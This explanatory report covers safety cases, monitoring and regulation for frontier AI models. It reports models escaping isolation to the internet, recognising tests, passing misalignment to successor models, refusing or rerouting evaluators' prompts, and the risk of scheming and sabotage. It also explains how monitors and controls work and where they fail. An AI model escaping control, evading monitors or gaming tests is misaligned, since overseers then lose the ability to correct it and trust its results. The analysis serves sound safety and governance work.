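Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. A majority vote would stop the flawed run half the time, while giving each reviewer a veto would stop it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Vetoes would also delay sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, 27% of them would be blocked. The benefit of vetoes is probably smaller in practice, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same pressure to keep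 up with competitors.

OpenAI tries to change those incentives. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. How much this helps depends on how heavily the same reviews reward better models.

A dissent report also works only if people feel free to dissent. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Their account is not neutral, because they are parties to the dispute. But if they are even partly right, an assigned critic may write a milder report than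 the case deserves.

Two other guidelines come close to what safety engineers want. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI carries out a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on the case, so approval lasts only while the case's assumptions hold. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, because the model may have passed on its faults by writing another model's training data or grading its answers.

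After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, such as removing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. Staff can ask for the raw records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

OpenAI had already published one such report in August, on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. This is a serious omission for anyone assessing a safety case, because the reasoning is some of the best evidence of why the models acted as they did. A duty to publish findings is much more useful if it also covers the evidence behind them.

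The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, which comes fairly late in a model's development. By then the developer has chosen the model's design and the text for its initial training, the early decisions that Feakins and colleagues most wanted developers to justify. Still, a safety case for each training run addresses part of Westover's complaint that checks before deployment come too late.

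### Three stages from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
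|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, for training, testing and research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | For staff's everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | As a product for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors everything these models do. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls the security staff and stops the work automatically.

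OpenAI also built a central "Control Room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works even if researchers haven't built a stop into their own programs, and if the Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. If this had worked as intended in September, and detection had still taken 15 minutes, the escape would have lasted about 15 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of the remaining delay is in detection, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

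Internal deployment at OpenAI is a big step because the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model. It then adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for customers. Staff who use OpenAI's coding tool normally have to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

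During the research stage, a model trying to escape would have to defeat the isolation. Once it is deployed internally, much depends on the model not trying, so the safety argument changes from control to trustworthiness. Most of the evidence for trustworthiness comes from tests in isolation, which a model may recognise as tests. The replays of real work are more convincing because they resemble what the model will do in deployment, although Astra sometimes recognised those as tests too.

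### What is in force and what is still proposed

OpenAI's announcements mix finished controls with intentions, so a reader could easily overestimate how much the company has put in place.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force since August, later extended to nearly all use of frontier models |
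| Stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model | Required since August |
| Frontier training without internet access, and a central way to stop models | In place by November |
| Alignment and monitoring tests before internal deployment | Required under the November scheme |
| Safety documentation, dissent reports, vetoes and automatic pauses for unanswered alerts | Recommended in September, when OpenAI had begun to put them into practice and expected to revise them |
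| Full safety cases for training | An aspiration |
| A framework that turns these practices into fixed rules | In preparation in September |

The controls in force are mainly technical, while most of the measures still pending in September concern argument and judgement. This order makes sense because a company can install a monitor faster than it can learn to write and challenge a good safety case. But it means OpenAI for now has safeguards without a complete argument that they are sufficient.

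The controls take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work being monitored. Existing commitments allow some reduction in these controls, because OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases. In those cases, OpenAI assesses the risk that a model will evade human oversight.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have also made commitments that apply before release, usually tied to a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that all three companies planned to test models during training and had set conditions for halting development. A developer that follows such a policy can start a training run without a written safety argument, and has to act only if the tests show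 the model has become too dangerous for its safeguards.

Anthropic came closest to requiring a safety case for a model it had not released. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" once a model's ability to automate AI research reached a certain level. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Its 2026 *Risk Report* contains such an argument. After the escapes of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. It took these steps in response to an emergency and did not present them as permanent conditions for starting a training run.

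Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The extension covers the danger that a model could do most of its harm inside the company, by speeding up or sabotaging the development of its successors. It would not have covered a cybersecurity test like the one in July, which was neither large-scale internal use nor AI research. Under the company's 2025 rules, a model that reached an alert threshold also needed a response plan approved by bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

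OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from ai-today.org, summarises the December proposal, which would require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed levels of capability. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not settled the threshold or how a developer would pass. It argues for shared rules on the grounds that a company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors.

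## Keeping the argument valid after release

A safety case depends on assumptions about tools, attackers and users, all of which can change even if the model does not. Aircraft engineers met this problem before AI developers did. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) notes that these engineers typically use a safety case to win approval for a design, although the system will usually change once it is in operation.

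The claim that no published jailbreak works on a model can be true on the day of release and false a week later, without anybody having made a mistake. On the traditional view, engineers should seldom have to update a safety argument, and if they have to do so after the system enters service, the argument was invalid from the start. That view is reasonable for an argument about the strength of a wing, but not for one that depends on which jailbreaks have been published.

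### How a dynamic safety case works

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a safety case that engineers keep checking while the system runs, so that they can find design assumptions that no longer hold before these cause an accident. The paper used an example from aviation.

Carmakers do this with safety performance indicators, which UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that an indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. The procedure goes roughly like this:

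1. Choose an assumption that the argument depends on, and find something measurable that would change if the assumption failed.
2. Set a limit that leaves enough time to act.
3. Collect the measurement for as long as the system is in use.
4. If it crosses the limit, reopen the linked claim and look for the cause.
5. Revise the argument, restrict how people use the system, or change the system itself.

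For a fleet of cars, a restriction could mean lower speeds, a ban on driving in certain areas or, in an extreme case, taking every car off the road. An AI developer could remove some of the model's tools, allow only vetted customers to use it or withdraw it.

Goemans and colleagues' inability argument about cyberattacks shows how this could work for AI. Suppose apprentices score 50% on the security puzzles without the model, and non-experts using the model scored 30% at release. The developer assumes that new scaffolding will add little to the non-experts' score. As an indicator, the developer estimates the score they would reach with the best public scaffolding, and sets a limit of 40%.

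Four months later, a public leaderboard shows that a new scaffold adds 12 points to the scores of similar models. The estimate rises to 42%, so the developer reopens the claim and repeats the test with the new scaffold. If the result is 38%, the argument still holds, with a smaller margin. If it is 47%, the model is still below the apprentices' score, but the next improvement could push it past that score, so the developer should start building safeguards. If it is 53%, the inability argument has failed, and the developer must have working safeguards or withdraw the model.

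Other assumptions need indicators of their own. The limits in this table are only illustrations:

| Argument | Assumption | Indicator | Reopen the claim if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | New scaffolding adds little | Estimated puzzle score with the best public scaffold | Above 40% |
| Inability | Customers cannot train the ability into the model | Puzzle score of test copies trained through the developer's own fine-tuning service | Above 40% |
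| Safeguards | Attackers need a day and a half to get each request past the safeguards | The red team's average over the past month | Below a day and a half |
| Safeguards | Monitoring catches 99% of attacks | Share of planted attacks that it catches | Below 99% |
| Safeguards | The attackers are lone novices | Confirmed attempts by organised groups | Above zero |

The first indicator is "leading" because it gives a warning, while the last is "lagging" because it changes only after something has gone wrong. UL 4600 does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. That rule matters even more for frontier AI, because the event that a lagging indicator records could be a catastrophe.

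*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes indicators that update while the system runs, those that update after an event such as a major software release, and those that people reassess only occasionally. An AI developer could measure its monitoring continuously and repeat its capability tests whenever it changed the model. Experts might consider twice a year whether the security puzzles still resemble real attacks.

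### What indicators miss

A measurement that crosses its limit shows that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the measurement stays within the limit. The red team's average could stay at a day and a half while a criminal group used a jailbreak that the team had never found. A large safety case also contains too many claims for each to have an indicator.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest adding indicators that check the other indicators. For example, if an accident happens without a warning from any indicator lower down in the argument, the set of indicators is inadequate. This check is sensible but lagging, because it finds the inadequacy only after an accident.

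Reopening one claim can affect many others. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and warns that engineers struggle to trace it through poorly structured documents. If a new scaffold raises the model's score on security puzzles, the developer has to reconsider every risk model that used the old score. It may also have to reconsider the safeguards argument, since a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable.

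Run-time monitoring typically shows whether the system has broken a rule but does not quantify confidence that the system will not fail, according to *CUBICS* (2026). A developer that wants to compare current risk with a numerical limit therefore still needs a model to turn the measurements into an estimate. Developers have little experience to draw on. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, notes that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

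A dynamic safety case could also tempt a developer to release a model on a weak argument and promise to fix it later, so the initial argument has to be strong enough to justify the release on its own, at least until the first measurements arrive.

### Events that can invalidate each argument

An inability argument fails when the model becomes able to do something it could not do in the tests. A developer can cause this by training the model further, connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing power for each task. Customers can cause it by fine-tuning the model on specialised data, and third parties can cause it by publishing better scaffolding.

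A safeguards argument can be weakened by changes in who uses the model. Someone may publish a jailbreak, or the model may attract attackers with more money and skill than the developer assumed. The developer can also undermine the argument by loosening a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, or by giving more customers access to a version with fewer refusals.

Some events threaten both arguments:

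| Event | Effect on the inability argument | Effect on the safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes the model | May add the missing ability | May remove the refusals |
| Another step in an attack becomes easier | Less help from the model may now be enough | Fewer successful requests may now be enough |
| A similar model causes an incident | Suggests that tests missed an ability | Suggests that the same safeguards may fail |
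| Researchers find that a standard test is misleading | Old scores lose their value | Old red-team results may lose theirs |

The second row is the easiest to overlook because nothing about the model has changed. Clymer and colleagues note that the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may get easier. Suppose novices usually fail at a particular laboratory step, and a company starts selling a kit for it. A model that was harmless because it could not explain that step might now provide everything else a novice needs. Monitoring the model would not reveal this, so somebody has to follow developments elsewhere.

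### How much time a developer has to respond

In Clymer and colleagues' misuse example, the developer keeps the red team working after release, sometimes for months on a single search, and feeds each new result into the uplift model. If the estimate of expected harm is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous red teaming to occasional tests, because it is hard to estimate how risk changes between tests. But continuous testing gets less realistic over time, because red-teamers eventually receive requests they have completed before and already know the answers.

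To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many releases. In the simulations, novices begin attacks at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. Risk then rises gradually because attackers still need time to complete their work, and in the published example it took three months to cross the limit. A developer that needs a month to respond would therefore have to notice the problem within two months.

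The three months depend on the numbers that Clymer and colleagues chose. The earlier example, in which five novices a year attempt an attack, leaves much less time because the protected assistant already added $8 million of expected harm a year, against a limit of $10 million. If a universal jailbreak appeared and all the attackers could use it at once, those who finished a week later would have had one week of full help. Interpolating between the example's figures puts the added harm at that point at about $14 million a year. After four weeks it would be about $40 million.

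A developer with those figures could not take a month to respond. It would have to restrict access within days or keep its normal risk much further below the limit. The time a developer can safely take depends on how much of its risk limit it has already used, so one that releases a model just under the limit has almost no time to respond.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt attacks. That seems optimistic, since a widely reported jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, as in a fire drill. Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly when it has to, but its customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

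### Ten attacks in ten million sessions

A developer can respond quickly only if it notices attacks, which is hard when they are rare. Suppose a model has 10 million sessions in a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose also that a monitor detects 99% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | 10,000 |

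The monitor makes few mistakes, yet only about one alert in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take more than 100 people working an eight-hour shift. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

The total number of alerts is also a poor indicator. With an average of 10,000 false alarms a day, the total would vary by about 100 from day to day through chance alone, which would hide a doubling of attacks from 10 to 20. The indicator has to count confirmed attacks, so it depends on how fast reviewers can work through the alerts.

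A second monitor can shorten the queue. Suppose it examines only the sessions that the first one flagged, passes on 99% of the harmful ones and dismisses 99% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 10 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a small team could handle. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both were language models with similar training, the second would probably also flag a harmless question about viruses that the first had flagged.

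Repeated alerts on one account are stronger evidence than a single alert. If false alarms are independent, a harmless user has a one in a billion chance of triggering three in three sessions, while the monitor would flag an attacker all three times about 97% of the time. But false alarms are not independent, since a virologist may set off the monitor every working day. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts so that fewer alerts appear on each. Developers can solve part of this problem by checking the virologist's identity in advance.

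Attacks that the monitor misses are even harder to count, because they produce no alert. A developer can plant attacks of its own and see how many the monitor catches. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300 planted attacks for the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

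Monitoring is better at stopping an attack that takes many sessions than one that needs a single good answer. A reviewer will almost certainly notice an attacker who needs 50 flagged sessions, but may not look at the alert from a single session until the attacker already has the answer.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All these responses require the developer to control the computers that run the model. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can run it on their own machines. The developer receives no record of what they do with it, cannot ban them and cannot make them install a better classifier. The developer can delete the original download, but not the copies. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer may not even know that a copy exists.

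After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still follow public leaderboards or look for traces of the model in new malware. It can revise its safety case if an indicator crosses a limit, but the revision will not make the copies people already have safer. An argument for publishing weights therefore has to cover everything people may later do with them, including fine-tuning and using them with tools that do not exist yet.

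Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a new method will give a particular model a dangerous ability. Over ten years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it if this happens, so its safety argument only has to hold until the next review. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a developer that plans to release them needs an argument that holds for the whole ten years and should demand a much larger safety margin first.

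Recital 115 of the EU AI Act lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft as risks that providers should consider in their security measures. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exception is logical because a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company's decision to publish can lower the protection that others must give their models.

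Once dangerous weights are in circulation, the remaining option is to make the rest of society harder to harm. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In their model, this lowers the damage from a successful attack or the attacker's chance of success, so it helps even when no safeguards are left. The company that lost or published the weights has no control over most of this work.

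### What the EU requires after release

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code sets out the details of four duties that the Act gives providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure.

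The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign it to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or when the model gets new tools. They must also monitor the model after release and, to help with this, give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The access requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. With this access, outsiders can repeat both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation tests on a model that is already in use.

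Before release, each company sends the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could work much like the limits in a dynamic safety case, but the code doesn't require companies to express them as numbers. A company could write "attackers find a serious new jailbreak" and later dispute whether a particular jailbreak was serious.

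The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions coming true
- a material change in the model's abilities, behaviour, tools or use
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were misleading

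If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For other events, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time", which it does not define. In the example of the five novices, even one week would have been too long.

Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it in three situations: the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report, the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The first exception leaves a gap, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The duty to update a weakened justification should cover that case, but only if the company notices the improvement and considers it material.

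OpenAI's governance framework words the first exception more loosely than the code does. The code requires the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) all to be unchanged, while OpenAI requires only that the capabilities have not *materially* changed. Under its own wording, OpenAI could skip an update after giving a model access to new tools, although it separately promises an update if new integrations materially increase risk.

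The EU's code requires signatories to update the safety argument itself, so adding new test results to the old reasoning is not enough. An updated report must contain an updated justification, based on a full new risk assessment, and a record of what the company changed and why. The report does not have to be a safety case in the engineers' sense, with a tree of claims and evidence.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

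| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can inspect models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

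It is less clear how much the AI Office will learn about what happens after release. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that regulators have limited insight into how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, which makes it harder to tell whether safeguards still work.

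### What California requires after release

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), these companies must review their published safety framework at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

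Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A California Assembly analysis records that, during the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. In those categories, the state will therefore receive lagging indicators and may never hear about near misses, which would have warned it earlier.

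None of these duties requires a company to revise its safety argument. If someone publishes a jailbreak for a model that the company has not modified, SB 53 does not require a new report on the model. The annual review covers the company's framework, which describes how it manages risk in general, so the company could complete the review without reconsidering why any particular model is safe.

The two sets of rules compare as follows:

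| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company review regularly? | Reports on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions, and its framework every year | Its framework every year |
| What if it changes the model? | A new assessment before a material change reaches the market | A new report if the modification is substantial |
| What if a new attack defeats the safeguards of an unchanged model? | An updated report, if the attack materially undermines the justification | No new report, though an incident may be reportable |
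| Must it revise the safety argument? | Yes, in the form of the justification in its report | No |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving the state ways to check what they say. The aim is to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules, and the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. This approach is defensible while nobody knows which practices work best. But a duty to keep the safety argument current would not require any particular practice, and it would produce the kind of evidence the law is meant to gather.

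Current UK Ministry of Defence policy, published in ASEMS, requires a safety case to be maintained through life. This goes further than either set of rules because it covers the argument itself, whether or not anyone has modified the equipment.

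## Whether the argument can be trusted, and by whom it is checked

A developer can keep a safety case up to date for years and still reach the wrong conclusion. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to use or sell the system, and their job is to argue that it is safe. Even when they are honest, they can give too much weight to evidence that supports their argument.

Suppose that 80% of the models companies want to release are safe. The authors can write a convincing case for 95% of the safe models, but also for 60% of the unsafe ones, because they decide which evidence to present. A reader who finds a case convincing should then put the chance that the model is safe at

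0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

which is only six points higher than before reading it. A convincing case is strong evidence only if its authors could rarely have written one for an unsafe model.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

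Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review, which concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the most serious fire dangers and that careful work on it would have prevented the disaster. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They considered it finished while many of its hazards were unresolved, and the independent adviser did not check the work properly.

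Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also mention a 2008 complaint by Tim Kelly, one of the main developers of Goal Structuring Notation, about safety cases that become "shelf-ware", which nobody opens again after approval. In 2017, Drew Rae and Rob Alexander described a related failure, "probative blindness", in which safety work makes people more confident without giving them much evidence about whether the system is safe. An AI company would have this problem if it tested its model only with crude requests that the model was bound to refuse.

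### Reporting the risk instead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks safety cases make researchers reason less well, because someone who has to write one starts looking for reasons why the model is safe. In 2025 he argued that companies should instead publish risk reports that estimate how dangerous their models are and share the evidence. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI, so he expects them to get more from evidence they can interpret for themselves than from an argument that only some of them accept.

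A risk report can also contain bad news. A report that estimates a 5% chance of disaster is still a good risk report, but a safety case with the same finding has failed, and the company has little reason to publish it. Greenblatt worries about tests whose good results would support a safety case but whose bad results would not change anyone's decision.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has rediscovered an old criticism of bad safety cases, one that safety engineers share. They describe the intended method fairly, but the Nimrod is a difficult example for it. The Ministry of Defence had standards, experienced contractors and an independent adviser and still got paper safety, so good methods evidently do not protect a safety case from people who have already decided what it will conclude.

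Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", partly to change how people thought about them. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that reviewers of an AI system should read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But having a second team argue the opposite side is useful whatever the document is called, so this history is no reason to reject the suggestion. OpenAI already does something similar with its dissent reports.

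Experts on safety cases disagree about how much priority they deserve. In an informal survey, Joshua Clymer, who led two of the main papers on AI safety cases, expected most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. He thought publishing one was not worth the work, and that risk reports were the better approach in the near term because they hindered AI development less and so were easier to get into law. An anonymous expert thought safety cases probably should be a major focus of AI governance, since a developer that wants to release a possibly dangerous model should explain why it is safe enough.

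The survey is limited evidence, because its author thanked only these two people for replying by email and took the other views from published work. It is still notable that someone who did so much to develop the method would not start with it.

### Whether companies could write a strong case in time

Greenblatt separately considered AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He asked whether a company could show that the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster from all its activities was very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of showing this if they built such AI within four years.

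One obstacle is securing the company's models against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable intelligence services, which Greenblatt thought no company was likely to achieve in that time. The other is scheming. He thought it about 15% likely that all the evidence would look favourable, and even then he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. The company would still need to reduce the risk twelvefold, to 0.25%, for example by showing that its restrictions would hold against a scheming model. He saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction of this kind would be infeasible for a company that wanted to stay competitive.

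AI could speed up the safety research. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, it would add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from AI systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases themselves.

He did not expect a company to stop work if it could not write a strong enough case. A pause might have to last for years, by which time the company would no longer be a leading developer. He also thought that a company should often not pause if it was more responsible than its rivals, because it could use its models to reduce the risks others created.

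These are one person's estimates, and the result depends on how much risk is allowed. Greenblatt thought a case for 5% risk was more feasible, though it would probably require the same level of security. Clymer was more hopeful. He thought that careful developers with a couple of years for research could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe, but he did not expect companies to be able to offer high assurance against extinction within five years. Neither view rules out a good safety case for a narrower claim, such as that a chatbot will not help novices make a known weapon.

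### From safety cases to risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic has moved in the direction Greenblatt recommended. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to need the "affirmative case" in its 2025 policy. But it admitted that such capability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy to require regular risk reports on its models.

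Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the newest version on the company's policy page on 2 December, uses both formats, but for different purposes:

| | A "strong argument" for safety | A Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who should write it | Every frontier developer whose models reach a threshold | Anthropic |
| What it should establish | That a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it |
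| When | At each threshold | Every three to six months |
| Is Anthropic committed to it? | Not unconditionally | Yes |

Anthropic promises to delay its work until it has a strong argument, but only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It explains that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is close to Greenblatt's prediction. Anthropic could therefore report a high risk and continue anyway if it judged the benefits worth it. If that decision depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report.

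Google DeepMind has kept safety cases for some decisions, and Anthropic's risk reports still contain similar arguments. In August 2026, Anthropic supported its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims. The first is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that several of the other claims would fail if this one were false. He objects most clearly to the seventh claim, that the company had considered enough kinds of threat. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz points out that ruling out eight known dangers is reassuring only if they are representative of the unknown ones.

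A failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same report supports his objection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious conversations.

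Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February risk report had rated the risk from these weapons as very low without considering the platforms. Anthropic now thinks the risk at the time was low rather than very low, and that it is more likely to have other problems of this kind that it does not know about.

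As with the Nimrod safety case, the document looked complete but its authors had overlooked a danger. Here, though, Anthropic found the error, published it and changed its earlier rating. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but now values them because Anthropic reveals mistakes that it did not have to disclose.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after the summer's cybersecurity incidents. This is good practice because it allows for the chance that the argument is wrong.

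Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the section on misalignment was faithful to them. The Next Web reports that Claude took 24 minutes, called the section largely faithful and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and accepted as fair. One was that part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. These criticisms are useful, but as Claude acknowledged, a review by one of the models under assessment cannot replace an independent one.

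### What an outside reviewer needs

How much a review adds depends on how many convincing cases for unsafe models the reviewer catches. In the earlier example, a reader of a convincing case was 86% confident that the model was safe. Suppose an outside reviewer rejects 80% of the convincing cases for unsafe models and 10% of those for safe ones. A reader's confidence in a model that passes is then about 97%. If the reviewer sees only what the authors chose to show and catches 20% of the unsafe models, the figure is 88%, so the review adds little.

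To catch more, the reviewer first needs the exact version of the model that the case describes, with the same safeguards and tools. This is difficult to arrange. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who did not notice the switch would have measured the wrong model. Unreleased models are even harder to check, because outsiders can test them only if the company allows it.

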